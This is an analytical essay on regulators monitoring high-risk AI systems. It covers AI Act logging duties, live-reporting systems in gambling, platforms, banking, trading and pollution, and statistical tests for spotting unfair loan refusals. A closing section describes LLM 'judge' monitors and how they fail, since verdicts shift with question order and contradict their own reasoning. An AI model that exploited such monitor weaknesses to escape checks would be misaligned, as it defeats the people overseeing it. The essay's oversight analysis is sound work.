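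The false review in the last row would pass every check because the record is complete, in sequence, correctly chained and promptly timestamped. These methods can show that nobody has changed a record since it was written, but they can't show that it was true in the first place. If the supplier sends the wrong income by mistake, the log will preserve that error too. Officials need other evidence, such as a payslip from the applicant, or login times showing that the officer who supposedly reviewed 200 applications on Friday was on holiday.

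### What the AI Act's logs and monitoring provide

European law already requires some of this record-keeping, but mainly for the operator's own use. Under Article 12 of the AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the product after sale and supervise its operation. The Act specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out faces in a crowd. Logs for these systems must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

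The Act does not list the fields that credit-scoring logs must contain, so a vendor could leave out the threshold and argue that its logs comply. Leaving out model versions would be harder to justify, because the logs would then be of little use for identifying a substantial modification.

The duties give operators and regulators quite different things.

| Duty | What the operator gets | What the regulator gets |
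|---|---|---|
| Logging (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | A record of events | The logs that the provider controls, after a reasoned request |
| Post-market monitoring by the provider (Article 72) | Data on how the system performs in use | The monitoring plan, as part of the technical documentation |
| Monitoring by the deployer (Article 26) | Early signs of trouble | A warning if the deployer sees a risk |
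| Reporting of serious incidents (Article 73) | A duty to investigate and correct the fault | A report, normally within 15 days |

Nothing in the right-hand column arrives continuously. The Act mentions access through an API, but for documentation and development data, not the decisions of a running system. Most of what the regulator receives without asking depends on the operator noticing a problem first.

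Suppose the lender bought its score from a vendor. The vendor must collect and analyse performance data, which "may be provided by deployers", so it could easily have no data on group B's approvals. If the lender is a regulated financial institution, it meets its own monitoring duty by following financial law on internal governance, and keeps the logs with its other financial records. That is convenient for the lender and its supervisor, but a broken feed could go unnoticed unless those rules were detailed enough.

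If somebody notices the fault, it could count as a serious incident, because the definition includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The provider must report the incident as soon as it finds a causal link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within 15 days of the provider or deployer becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If the lender discovers the milder version of the broken feed on day 60, the system will already have wrongly refused 900 people, and the authority might not hear of it until day 75. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

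To protect the evidence, Article 73 requires the provider to inform the authorities before it alters the system, during its investigation, in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. But Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Act does not specifically require the provider to report its findings. They also argue that the Act relies too heavily on reports made before a product goes on sale, and that regulators of AI agents need continuing visibility into how the agents behave. The same argument applies to the lender, whose data feed could break long after the vendor had completed its paperwork.

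Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists Articles 72 and 73 as applicable since 2 August 2026 to AI in certain regulated products. The amended Act supports that date, because the postponement did not cover these two articles. But they can have little effect yet, because they concern high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify systems as high-risk and set their requirements do not yet apply.

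Operators also have little official help with the details. Lawmakers first told the European Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by 2 February 2026. The July amendments replaced the binding template with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules start to apply to credit scoring. An overview of the planned guidance, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, describes the new template as voluntary.

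The European Union postponed the high-risk rules partly because technical standards were late. In the forum discussion of *Article 14 at runtime*, the post included a question about whether any European standards work dealt with recording individual actions while a system runs, and none of the replies named any. A regulator that wants comparable records from twenty lenders would therefore have to prescribe the fields itself, or the lenders will build twenty formats that somebody has to reconcile later.

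### The case against live access

The most serious objection is that a live interface could turn the regulator into a collector of personal data. Twenty lenders, each with 1,000 applications a day, would produce 7.3 million records a year, many describing the incomes and debts of people who had only applied for a loan. Article 78 of the AI Act allows authorities to request only data that is strictly necessary and requires them to delete it once they no longer need it. A permanent stream of complete applications would be hard to reconcile with either rule. Daily totals, fingerprints and small samples would be much easier to justify, although officials would have to ask the lender before exploring an unexpected pattern.

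The same stream would attract thieves, because a break-in at the regulator could expose the customer records of every lender rather than just one. Leaving the detailed records with the lenders removes the central store, but a thief using an official's stolen account could still fetch records from all twenty. The regulator can limit the damage by requiring two officials to approve each large request and by capping how many records anyone can fetch in a day.

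Businesses will object that the data reveal trade secrets. This objection, too, is much stronger against a complete stream than against totals. A year of records, each with 15 inputs and the resulting score, would be enough to train a close copy of the lender's model. The Data Ethics Commission warned that somebody could combine individual pieces of company data into a comprehensive picture of how a firm works and pass it to competitors. Officials have a duty of confidentiality, but a dishonest employee or a leak could still expose the data. The regulator needs some individual records to check the totals, but it rarely needs all of them.

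Officials may dislike a live interface too, because they could be blamed for not acting on what it shows. If group B's figures fall on 1 March and the regulator acts in May, journalists will ask why it waited two months, and the lender may argue that the regulator saw the figures and did not object. The law can deal with the lender's argument by stating that receiving data doesn't amount to approving them. The regulator should still have to answer the journalists, because an authority that demands sensitive data and leaves them unread intrudes on people's privacy without protecting anyone. Fear of blame is a good reason to collect only what somebody will read, and to publish how often that person reads it.

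Operators will steer towards whatever the interface measures, and the design can't fully prevent this. Suppose the regulator watches the share of group B's applications that the lender approves, and a fault has reduced it from 60% to 55%, or 165 out of 300. The lender could repair the fault, or it could change its website so that 25 people who are likely to be refused give up before submitting. The share would then return to 60%, or 165 out of 275, without the lender approving anyone else. The lender could also approve more people for loans too small to be useful.

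Counting everyone who starts an application would expose the first trick, and recording loan amounts would expose the second, but a determined lender could then look for a third. The regulator can respond by withholding which additional figures it will examine next month, provided that the full records exist and it has the right to fetch them. It should still make the standard itself public, because firms have to know what the law expects of them.

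## What existing live-reporting systems have shown

Regulators of gambling, social media, banking, stock trading and air pollution already receive regular data from the organisations they supervise, and some of these systems have run for more than a decade. They show what tends to go wrong when a live interface like the invented lender's is used in practice.

### Gambling companies' records

Denmark and the Netherlands make online gambling companies keep a separate set of records for the regulator. In Denmark, each company converts its data on games and bets into a fixed format called Standard Records and saves it in SAFE, a data store that the company runs. The Danish Gambling Authority connects to SAFE over an encrypted link (Danish Gambling Authority, 2025).

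A second system, TamperToken, reveals later changes to the records. The company fetches a token with a secret key from the authority, uses the key to compute a code from its records, and sends the code back. If somebody later alters a bet, the records no longer produce the code that the authority holds. The method closely resembles the outside timestamps suggested for the lender. The Danish Ministry of Taxation's 2012 *Instructions for technical requirements* allow a company to correct honest mistakes by filing replacement data that refer to the original file.

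The records have proved harder to analyse than to protect. Anders Dorph, the authority's director, explained in Focus Gaming News' *Gaming supplier licences have led to closer dialogue with the industry* that Denmark designed its reporting rules to burden operators as little as possible. The authority therefore has to harmonise the companies' data before it can use them against match-fixing. Software to detect abnormalities automatically was still a long-term aim more than ten years after the first instructions.

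The Dutch market for online gambling opened on 1 October 2021. Each licensed company must record game data in a "control database" in near real time, and the regulator, the Kansspelautoriteit, can access this database directly, as SBC News reported in *KSA* (2025). The data is pseudonymised, so officials see codes instead of players' names. The Kansspelautoriteit also includes the database in its assessment scheme for gaming systems, so assessors must examine the interface as well as the games.

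Faulty data can persist long after a regulator notices it, as happened at Holland Casino, the state-owned casino company. It received its online licence in September 2021, although the regulator warned that its database did not meet the legal requirements. In December the data were still wrong. Holland Casino said it had solved the problem, but in February 2022 the regulator found new problems, according to Focus Gaming News' *KSA warns that Holland Casino could face sanctions*. The Kansspelautoriteit (2023) issued a binding instruction on 26 October 2023, giving the company six weeks to comply. Holland Casino objected, but the District Court of The Hague told it to comply, and the regulator then warned that it could face a fine or lose its licence.

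More than two years passed between the first warning and the binding instruction. At the invented lender, a delay that long would leave about 750,000 decisions without reliable records. The mistake was probably letting the company launch before its interface worked. An operator that is already earning money has less reason to fix the problem quickly and can argue instead.

When the Kansspelautoriteit ran automated quality checks on all active licence holders, it found one or more possible shortcomings at every one of them, not just Holland Casino (Focus Gaming News' *Dutch regulator intensifies supervision of gaming operators’ control databases*). The shortcomings varied in nature, severity and frequency, so some may have been trivial or false alarms. In its market report on the second half of 2025, the regulator still described its data on licences and player accounts, which come partly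 from the databases, as detailed and reliable. Both can be true, because records may be good enough for national totals but too poor to prove a case against one company.

The data first appeared in the regulator's half-yearly market report in April 2025, three and a half years after the market opened (Kansspelautoriteit (2025)). In *Tweede meting effecten op de online gokmarkt*, the regulator has since used records from 29 companies to study how players responded to new rules on deposit limits.

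The databases have also helped with enforcement. In May 2026 the Kansspelautoriteit (2026) sanctioned the gambling company 711 after an investigation into its duty of care towards players. Inspectors used the control database to choose ten players, then examined the company's files on them. They could not learn from betting records whether an employee had phoned a player who was losing too much, but they could use the records to choose players for whom this was worth checking.

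The databases cover only the legal market. If recorded losses fall after a new deposit limit, players may be gambling less, or they may have moved to illegal sites. A credit regulator would have the same difficulty with people who stop applying to licensed lenders and borrow from loan sharks instead.

### Europe's database of moderation decisions

Removing a post resembles refusing a loan more than taking a bet does, because people can disagree about whether the decision was right. Under Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that restricts a post because it is illegal or breaks the platform's terms must issue a "statement of reasons". Article 24(5) requires platforms to send these statements to a European Commission database without undue delay. *Automated Transparency* (2024) calls the database revolutionary because older transparency reports gave only totals for periods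 of six months or more.

In *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), Trujillo and colleagues analysed all 353.12 million statements that eight social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days, an average of about 41 a second. An official who read one statement a minute would need more than 30 working years to read an average day's submissions.

Trujillo and colleagues compared the statements with one another and with the platforms' own transparency reports. They found striking inconsistencies, and X had the most. This was partly because the form gave platforms no explicit way to report action against an account instead of a post. The researchers concluded that the data might be unreliable because platforms report on themselves.

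The EU later harmonised the platforms' transparency reports, but *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) still finds inconsistencies between the reports and the database. The two should give the same count of restrictions that platforms imposed on their own initiative for breaches of their terms.

Platforms also choose the legal ground in different ways. LinkedIn and Pinterest said they file content under their terms if it breaks both the terms and the law. Snapchat and TikTok said they base all their own-initiative actions on their terms. A search of the database for illegal content that these platforms found themselves would therefore show very little, however much they had removed.

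Lenders could cause the same confusion without breaking any rule. Suppose an applicant has a low income and a missed payment. One lender records "low income" as the reason for refusal and another records "credit history". A regulator comparing the two would think their lending policies differ, when only their reporting does. Letting lenders record several reasons, or fixing the order in which they must pick one, would prevent this.

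Researchers could expose the discrepancies because the database is public and the platforms had published a second set of figures. The European database records many individual decisions, but no one can use it to judge whether a platform was right to remove a post, because each statement contains the platform's reason and not the post itself.

### Direct collection from banks in Rwanda

The National Bank of Rwanda, the country's central bank, began building an electronic data warehouse in 2017 to collect data directly from financial firms' computers. Its supervisory work had grown quickly. Rwanda had set up more than 400 savings and credit cooperatives in 2009, and mobile phone companies began offering financial services in 2010, according to the World Bank's *Leveraging ‘suptech’ for financial inclusion in Rwanda*.

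What firms send depends on the type of firm and the subject. The National Bank of Rwanda's *Reporting Requirements Regulation No 2100/2018* (2018) requires foreign-exchange reports the same day, and monthly and quarterly reports within five working days. It allows both automated and non-automated delivery. Many of the cooperatives don't have suitable IT systems, so they fill in Excel templates instead.

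Rwanda's central bank listed the required fields, automated validation checks and a scale of fines in *Directive No 2500/2018* (2018). The directive also provides for "readiness flags", which mark data as ready for extraction. Firms still fill in the template before the regulator collects the data, although the system is often described as one in which the regulator pulls it. Validation can catch an empty field or an impossible date, but it would miss a plausible false figure.

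In *Remittance Data Reporting* (2023), Wilson Kamali, the central bank's director of statistics, explained why the bank chose to automate. It wanted faster, broader and more detailed data. It also wanted to spare firms the work of adding up figures and some of the cost of compliance, though these were aims rather than measured savings.

The clearest result of Rwanda's system is a dashboard that gives weekly figures on how many people have access to financial services and use them, where officials used to depend on an infrequent survey (CGAP's *Granular data for more equitable financial systems*). Rwanda has shown that a central bank can collect detailed data from firms of very different sizes, provided it gives the small ones a simpler way to report. This is not evidence that the data help officials catch misconduct.

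### The American audit trail

The Consolidated Audit Trail, which records orders for shares and options across American markets, is the largest of these systems, and its cost is the best documented. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises those markets, reviewed the system's history in the *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026).

The SEC ordered the exchanges to create the audit trail in 2012 and approved their plan in 2016. In July 2024, twelve years after the order, the exchanges reported that they had finished. The audit trail has cost over $500 million to build, according to Accounting Today's *SEC reduces cost of consolidated audit trail*.

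Exchanges and brokers report each order's receipt, routing, modification, cancellation and execution. A central processor links these reports so that officials can follow one order through several firms. Reports on Monday's trading are due by 8 a.m. on Tuesday, and firms get a first list of errors by noon. Officials receive raw data by 8 a.m. on Wednesday, firms have until 8 a.m. on Thursday to send corrections, and the final linked version is due six days after the trade. The audit trail is continuous but not live, because its designers accepted this delay in exchange for better data.

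The order data are valuable because they show what people tried to do as well as what they did. In spoofing, for example, a trader places orders they intend to cancel, to mislead others about demand. An older American system, "electronic blue sheets", covers only completed trades, so it would miss the cancelled orders. The SEC says it uses the audit trail to investigate such manipulation. But in April 2026 it opened a review of the effectiveness, use and cost of its data sources, so it did not regard the audit trail's value as settled.

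The running costs were far above the forecast.

| | Forecast in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Records a year | 14.6 trillion | 154 trillion in 2024 |
| Yearly cost of the central system | $55.8 million | $248 million in the first budget for 2025, later cut to $188 million; $156 million budgeted for 2026 |

Volume was more than ten times what the plan had assumed, while the budget rose at most four and a half times, so each record cost less than the SEC had expected. Cloud hosting takes about half of the 2026 budget, judging from the yearly rates in the CAT LLC (2025) budget notes. These figures exclude what brokers spend on preparing their reports, which the SEC was still asking them about in 2026.

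Officials have cut costs mainly by keeping and processing less data. Under changes approved in March 2026, the exchanges may delete all data after three years and some options quotes after six months. XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) reports that the SEC expected the changes to save $50 million to $70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget. Schiffrin, a critic quoted in FTF News' *SEC implements cost savings plan for CAT system*, called this "death by a thousand cuts" and predicted that investors would lose protection. Three years of data is enough for most inquiries, but a fraud can last longer.

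The parties also disputed who should pay. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the order that divided the cost between exchanges and brokers. In 2026 the SEC approved a new arrangement that lets the exchanges bill brokers only until March 2028. Opponents challenged that in court too.

A separate dispute arose over privacy because the original plan would have collected investors' social security numbers, dates of birth, names and addresses in one place. The SEC dropped the social security numbers and full birth dates in 2020, and in 2025 it exempted the exchanges from collecting Americans' names, addresses and birth years. In January 2026 it made these changes permanent and let the exchanges delete the personal details they already held. Each customer now has a code that lets officials follow one person's trading across brokers, but they have to ask the brokers to learn who the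 person is.

That compromise keeps most of the system's value, but it did not end the argument. *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT* (Randall, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the SEC's inspector general was investigating a leak of case files, and that the American Securities Association, a trade group, used the leak to demand that the agency remove ordinary investors' identifiers too. The leak is evidence of how carefully the agency handles sensitive material in general, and people who doubt that care will not want it to hold more. It doesn't show that anyone broke into the audit trail.

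On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail from the 29 exchanges and associations that run it, and to fund it with money from Congress. Firms would keep reporting much the same data. The American Securities Association, which had called the audit trail "a honeypot of sensitive investor information", welcomed the plan (Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*).

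The proposal also includes rules for clocks, which matter because records can't reliably establish who acted first if two firms' clocks are out of sync. Most clocks would have to stay within 50 milliseconds of federal time, and firms would check them before the markets open and during the day. Comments are due by 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026).

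### Automated meters and a view from space

Two studies of air pollution in China come closest to testing whether continuous data are true. Cities switched to automated monitoring on different days, and the first study, *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022), compared the reported concentration of PM10, a measure of airborne particles, just before and just after each switch. The air is unlikely to change abruptly on the day a new monitor starts up, so a jump in the figures suggests that the earlier ones were too low.

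Across 654 such comparisons, reported PM10 rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. The estimates were positive in more than 70% of cities and individually statistically significant in 33 of those cities, according to the American Economic Association. Under-reporting therefore seems to have been widespread but not universal. New instruments can also read higher than old ones, which might explain part of the increase. But Greenstone and colleagues found more under-reporting in poorer cities, which a difference between instruments would not obviously explain.

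Online searches for face masks and air filters rose after automation made the figures more accurate, which suggests that residents had been protecting themselves too little because they trusted the old numbers.

An automated meter can still mislead if the polluter runs it. After China tightened its limits on sulphur dioxide from coal power plants in July 2014, the plants' continuous monitors reported a 13.9% fall in concentrations. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) found that satellite measurements showed a decline about half as large on average.

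That ratio alone does not prove cheating, because a satellite also picks up sulphur dioxide from other sources near the plant. The regional pattern is more suspicious, because the two sets of data matched worst in the regions with the toughest new limits, including the areas around Beijing and Shanghai (MIT's *Checking China's pollution by satellite*). Plants there had the most to gain from a low reading. Karplus and colleagues concluded that officials should check the quality of the data more closely, and they could identify which regions to check first.

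Automation stopped officials from writing down lower numbers, but plants still had an interest in low readings. Even accurate readings can be misleading, as they were from the American monitors that ran one day in six.

### How the systems compare

| System | What the regulator gets, and when | Check on the data | What it has revealed | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish gambling | Bets and games in a fixed format | A code that exposes later edits | Material for work on match-fixing | Data need harmonising before use |
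| Dutch gambling | Game data in near real time | Automated quality checks | Players whose files deserved inspection | Possible faults at every company, and years of delay at one |
| EU moderation decisions | Individual decisions, without undue delay | Researchers' comparison with platforms' reports | Platforms' inconsistent reporting | Self-reported reasons, without the posts |
| Rwandan finance | Reports from daily to quarterly | Automated validation | Weekly figures on access to finance | Many small firms can't automate |
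| US audit trail | Raw order data after two days, linked and corrected data after six | Error checks and corrections | Cancelled orders that trade records omit | Delay, cost and the privacy dispute |
| Chinese city air | Automated pollution readings | Comparison with earlier reports | Earlier under-reporting | Manual reports had been too low |
| Chinese power plants | Continuous emissions readings | Satellites | Doubtful reports where limits were toughest | The polluter runs the meter |

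The satellite is the only check in this table that measures the same thing without relying on the firm. The others can show that a record is complete, consistent or unedited.

### From stakes and emissions to refused loans

Gambling and pollution regulators use agreed units, such as euros staked or micrograms of dust, which are the same for every company and city. Officials can add the figures up, compare firms and set a limit. Refused applications are just as easy to count, but there is no agreed unit for wrongful refusals. Someone first has to decide what would justify a refusal, and two lenders with different tolerances for risk could reasonably disagree about the same applicant.

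For this reason, the gambling databases apply best to the parts of lending already measured in euros, such as loan size, interest and repayments. The tamper protection applies completely, since a code computed from loan decisions works the same way as one computed from bets. The Dutch experience with faulty data applies fully to lending too. Gambling regulators have a common European standard for these reports, EN 17531 (BSI's *Reporting in support of supervision of online gambling services* (2023)), but a credit regulator would have to write its own.

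The American costs hardly carry over, because the twenty lenders' 7.3 million records a year are about what the audit trail took in every second of an average trading day in 2024. The privacy dispute is more relevant. A regulator might want to know whether the same people are refused everywhere because all twenty lenders buy the same score. It would need a shared code for each person to follow them from lender to lender, and many applicants would object to that, as American investors did.

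Unlike the old Chinese reports, a lender's log is already written by software. Automating its delivery would therefore improve honesty less than it did in China, and it would not fix the broken data feed.

The satellite is harder to imitate, and the nearest equivalent for credit is to lend to a few refused applicants. The invented lender refuses about 400 people a day. If it lent to a random 1% of them, it would make about 1,460 of these loans a year, some 440 of them to people in group B. Repayments on these loans would show how often the model turns away people who would have repaid. Ordinary records can't show this, however many the lender collects.

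The experiment is slow and costly. With two-year loans, the first year's results would be complete only after three years, and by then the lender would have retrained its model about a dozen times. Some of these borrowers would default, which would cost the lender money and leave the borrowers in debt because of the experiment. A repaid loan proves only that the forecast was wrong. Whether the refusal was also unfair depends on what the lender knew at the time and how it treated others with the same record.

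## Interpreting live data and acting on it

If the hypothetical lender made loans to a random 1% of refused applicants, its regulator would get good evidence, but only after three years. The live interface delivers figures every night. To use them, officials need to know how large a change must be before they act, and what action they may then take.

### What to watch

Officials can watch five things. The table uses the milder version of the broken data feed, in which income data is missing each day for 60 of the 300 people in group B and the system approves 165 people in the group instead of 180.

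| Signal | When it shows the fault | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | On the first day, when missing incomes jump from a handful to 60 | The model may cope well with the change |
| Decisions | After about four to nine days | Different people may be applying |
| Overrides by employees | After days or weeks, if somebody reads the refusals | Employees may accept whatever the software decides |
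| Complaints | After weeks, or never | Applicants can't see the fault |
| Repayments | After months or years | Only approved applicants have a loan to repay |

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, behaviour or accuracy. It usually appears in the inputs first. For example, 60 missing incomes in a day are far too many to be chance. But a change in the inputs isn't necessarily harmful. If the share of self-employed applicants rises from 10% to 40%, a drift alarm is correct, yet officials still don't know whether the model treats those applicants properly.

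Overrides show what people who know the work think of the score. If loan officers normally reverse 2% of refusals and begin to reverse 6%, they have probably noticed something wrong with the scores. A rate of zero is harder to interpret, because the model may be excellent or nobody may be checking its decisions.

Complaints are a weak signal for this kind of fault. Suppose 2% of refused applicants complain. The lender normally refuses 400 people a day and receives eight complaints. With the broken feed it refuses 415 and receives 8.3, too small a difference to notice. The number also depends on how easy it is to complain. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that Facebook and Instagram users had needed 11 to 20 clicks to reach the tool for reporting illegal content. Meta has promised to cut this to two, so reports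 could rise sharply even if the amount of illegal content stays the same.

### When repayments improve because of a fault

A credit score is meant to predict repayment, but lenders can't observe whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the system's own decisions determine which cases have a known outcome.

Selective labels can make a fault look like an improvement. Suppose the system normally approves 180 people in group B each day, and 171 of them, or 95%, repay. The broken feed removes 15 of those people, most of them near the threshold, and 12 of the 15 would have repaid. The lender now makes 165 loans and 159 people repay, or 96.4%. A regulator that watched only the repayment rate would see the lender's results improve.

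The records can't show how many good borrowers the group contains either. In normal times, 171 of the group's 300 daily applicants repay, nine default and the lender refuses 120. Any number of those 120 might have repaid a loan, so the number of good borrowers could be anywhere from 171 to 291.

Random loans are the most reliable remedy, but officials can recover some of the missing information more cheaply. They can look at approved applicants who only just reached the threshold. If these people repay almost as often as those with much higher scores, the threshold is probably too strict, although this reveals little about applicants far below it. Credit bureaus may also have records showing whether refused applicants borrowed elsewhere and repaid. But those who found another lender were probably safer than those who didn't, and their loans may have had different terms.

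Where people make the final decision, officials can also compare strict loan officers with lenient ones. Suppose the lender assigns cases to them at random. A strict officer approves 60 of every 100 applicants, of whom 56 repay, and a lenient officer approves 70, of whom 63 repay. If the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would have approved, plus ten others, then seven of those ten repaid. The method depends on this assumption, which may not hold because the two officers may prefer different kinds of applicant.

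Missed first payments show trouble within weeks instead of years. They help with loans the lender should have refused, but not with refusals.

### Too many tests

Decisions are therefore the most useful thing to monitor for unfair refusals, but running an ordinary statistical test on them every night can produce frequent false alarms. At the usual 5% level, a test raises a false alarm on one in 20 days when nothing is wrong. If the regulator tests 20 independent measures a day, it will get one false alarm a day on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

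In practice, the measures are correlated, because a busy day at one branch affects several at once. The average is still one false alarm a day, but the alarms cluster, with more quiet days in between. Either way, officials will soon learn to ignore them.

Repeating a test as more data arrive causes a similar problem. An auditor who finds no gap after 500 decisions, collects another 500 and tests again runs a second risk of a false alarm. The usual 5% limit on false alarms holds only if the auditor fixes the number of decisions in advance and tests once.

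### Control charts

Factories have dealt with this since the 1920s by using control charts. The simplest kind plots a daily figure and raises an alarm when it falls outside limits based on its normal variation. For group B, the normal figure is 180 approvals and the standard deviation is

√(300 × 0.60 × 0.40) ≈ 8.5.

Limits three standard deviations from the average lie at about 155 and 205. A healthy lender's daily approvals cross them about once a year. If a fault cuts average approvals to 135, the chart will almost certainly show it on the first day. A fall to 165 would cross the lower limit on only about one day in nine, and the chart does not combine results across days.

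A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up shortfalls over successive days. The regulator picks a reference value halfway between the healthy figure and the figure expected under the fault it wants to detect, here 172.5. Each day it adds any shortfall below that value to a running total, or subtracts any excess, and resets the total to zero if it would become negative. Suppose the lender approves 168, 163, 170 and 160 people in group B on four successive days. The total rises to 4.5, 14, 16.5 and 29. If the alarm is set at 25, it goes off on the fourth day, and a fault of this size takes about four days to detect on average. A healthy lender would set off the alarm about once every two years.

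These figures assume that applicants are independent and that every day is alike. More people with steady jobs might apply at the start of the month, which would make the approval rate vary more than the formula predicts. Officials should measure normal variation from several months of past records and check that the system was working properly during those months. If they set the centre line from records made after the feed broke, 165 approvals will appear normal on the chart, and repairing the feed may set off an alarm.

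### Testing by betting

A newer method keeps its guarantee however often officials look. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, imagine a sceptic who bets that a system treats two groups differently. The sceptic starts with 1 unit of money. Each round reveals one decision about someone in group A and one about someone in group B, where 1 means approval and 0 means refusal. The sceptic's wealth *K* then changes from round *t* − 1 to round *t* by this formula:

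*K*ₜ = *K*ₜ₋₁ × (1 + *λ*ₜ × (*A*ₜ − *B*ₜ)).

Here *λ* is the stake, a number between −1 and 1 that the sceptic must choose before seeing the two decisions. With a stake of 0.1, wealth grows by 10% if the system approves only the person in group A, shrinks by 10% if it approves only the person in group B, and stays the same if it approves both or neither.

If the two approval rates are equal, the bet is fair and the sceptic can't expect to make money with any strategy. A theorem called Ville's inequality limits the chance that the sceptic's wealth ever reaches 20 units to one in 20. Officials can therefore check the total every night for years and stop as soon as it reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of falsely accusing the lender. To limit the risk to 1%, they wait until the total reaches 100.

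The next table shows the invented lender with a fixed stake of 0.1 and 300 pairs a day, assuming each day's results match the true rates exactly.

| | No fault (60% and 60%) | Broken feed (60% and 55%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs a day in which only A's applicant gets a loan | 72 | 81 |
| Pairs a day in which only B's applicant gets a loan | 72 | 66 |
| Wealth after day 1 | 0.49 | 2.2 |
| Wealth after day 2 | 0.24 | 4.6 |
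| Wealth after day 3 | 0.11 | 10.0 |
| Wealth after day 4 | 0.06 | 21.4 |

The sceptic passes 20 on the fourth day. Real results vary more from day to day, and an unlucky run could easily take twice as long. The example also makes the method look better than it would in practice, because a stake of 0.1 is close to ideal for a gap of five points, and nobody would know the gap beforehand. Chugg and colleagues start the stake at zero and use a formula to adjust it after each result, so the sceptic needs some time to learn which way to bet.

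A fixed stake is also slow to detect a fault that starts late. After ten healthy days, the sceptic would typically have 0.0007 units left and would need about 13 days of faulty decisions to reach 20. The adjustable stake reduces this loss by shrinking while the groups look equal, and Chugg and colleagues prove that the expected delay after a change is of the same order as if betting had started at the change. The regulator could also start a new sceptic with fresh money each month. Each new sceptic has a 5% risk of raising a false alarm, so one measure would produce at most about one false alarm every 20 months on average.

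Chugg and colleagues compared betting-based tests for unfairness with ordinary statistical tests on credit, census and insurance data. In the few cases where repeating an ordinary test on successive batches detected unfairness sooner, it also flagged a fair model as unfair more than half the time. Halving the permitted false-alarm rate with each new batch can correct this, but the rate falls to about 1 in 20,000 by the tenth batch, and the corrected test usually detected real unfairness later than betting did.

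One refinement lets the auditor draw a single random number and use it to lower the threshold if the data run out before the sceptic reaches 20 units. A sceptic who ends with 10 units would then win half the time. This is statistically valid but unsuitable for a regulator, because a lender could hardly be expected to accept a verdict that depended on a random draw.

The method can also test other definitions of fairness, such as equal approval rates among people who would repay. This brings back the problem of selective labels, although random loans help. When an auditor collects data with unequal but known probabilities, Chugg and colleagues give more weight to the cases that were less likely to appear. If a refused applicant had a 1% chance of receiving a random loan and received one, that applicant would count as 100 people. The test then takes much longer, because a few heavily weighted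 cases dominate the result.

### Choosing between false alarms and delay

Every method involves a trade-off between false alarms and delay. The figures below are for the same five-point fault. The betting figures assume a well-chosen stake and a fault that starts when the betting does.

| Method | False alarms at a healthy lender | Average delay | People wrongly refused meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
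| Ordinary 5% test of each day's approvals | One every 20 days | 2.3 days | 35 |
| Control chart with limits at three standard deviations | About one a year | 9 days | 135 |
| Cumulative sum chart | About one in two years | 4 days | 60 |
| Betting up to 20 units | At most a 5% chance of ever having one | 4 days | 60 |
| Betting, with a gap of up to three points allowed | At most a 5% chance of ever having one | 30 days | 450 |

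The last row uses a version that Chugg and colleagues designed to tolerate small gaps. Two sceptics each start with half the money, and each pays a small charge per round that cancels out the permitted gap. The wait grows from four days to about 30, because the evidence must now show a gap above three points and the true gap is only five. The delay is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the excess over three points, so a true gap of four points would take much longer still to detect.

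The regulator can use different rows for different purposes. It could use the cumulative sum chart to decide when to ask the lender a question, since a mistaken question does little harm, and the slower test to decide whether the lender has broken the three-point rule.

The number of charts matters as much as the method. With 20 lenders and 20 measures each, even limits set at three standard deviations give about one false alarm a day, and the regulator needs staff to investigate it. Watching fewer measures, or raising an alarm only when two related measures move together, would help more than a more sophisticated formula.

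### Language models as judges

Counts and tests can't show whether a refusal letter explains the decision properly or whether a chatbot has manipulated a customer. Some developers therefore want language models to read a system's outputs as it runs and check whether the outputs comply with the law. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) presents an open-source tool that does this. A separate "judge" model scores each answer on criteria such as privacy and human oversight, and the tool suspends a system whose scores fall below a threshold. When judge models disagree strongly, the tool passes the case to a person.

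Dussert tested four small models that run on a laptop. Each judged 49 prepared cases by answering four yes-or-no questions per case, and Dussert compared the answers with the expected ones. With the questions in their original order, agreement ranged from 51.5% to 71.9%, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

Changing only the order of the questions changed the results a great deal. The best judge's agreement on privacy fell by 25 percentage points, and its average over three orders was 69.1%. Some judges described a violation correctly in their reasoning and then marked the answer as compliant. The weakest judge's reasons matched its verdicts 93% of the time, but the verdicts were hardly better than chance, so a person who read its explanations would probably have trusted it too much.

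Giving each criterion to the judge that was best at it raised agreement to 72.6%. But Dussert used the same 49 cases to choose the judges and to score them, so the improvement is likely to be smaller on new cases. Dussert acknowledges that the margin of error is around 30 points, with about ten cases per criterion. Experts have not yet checked the expected answers.

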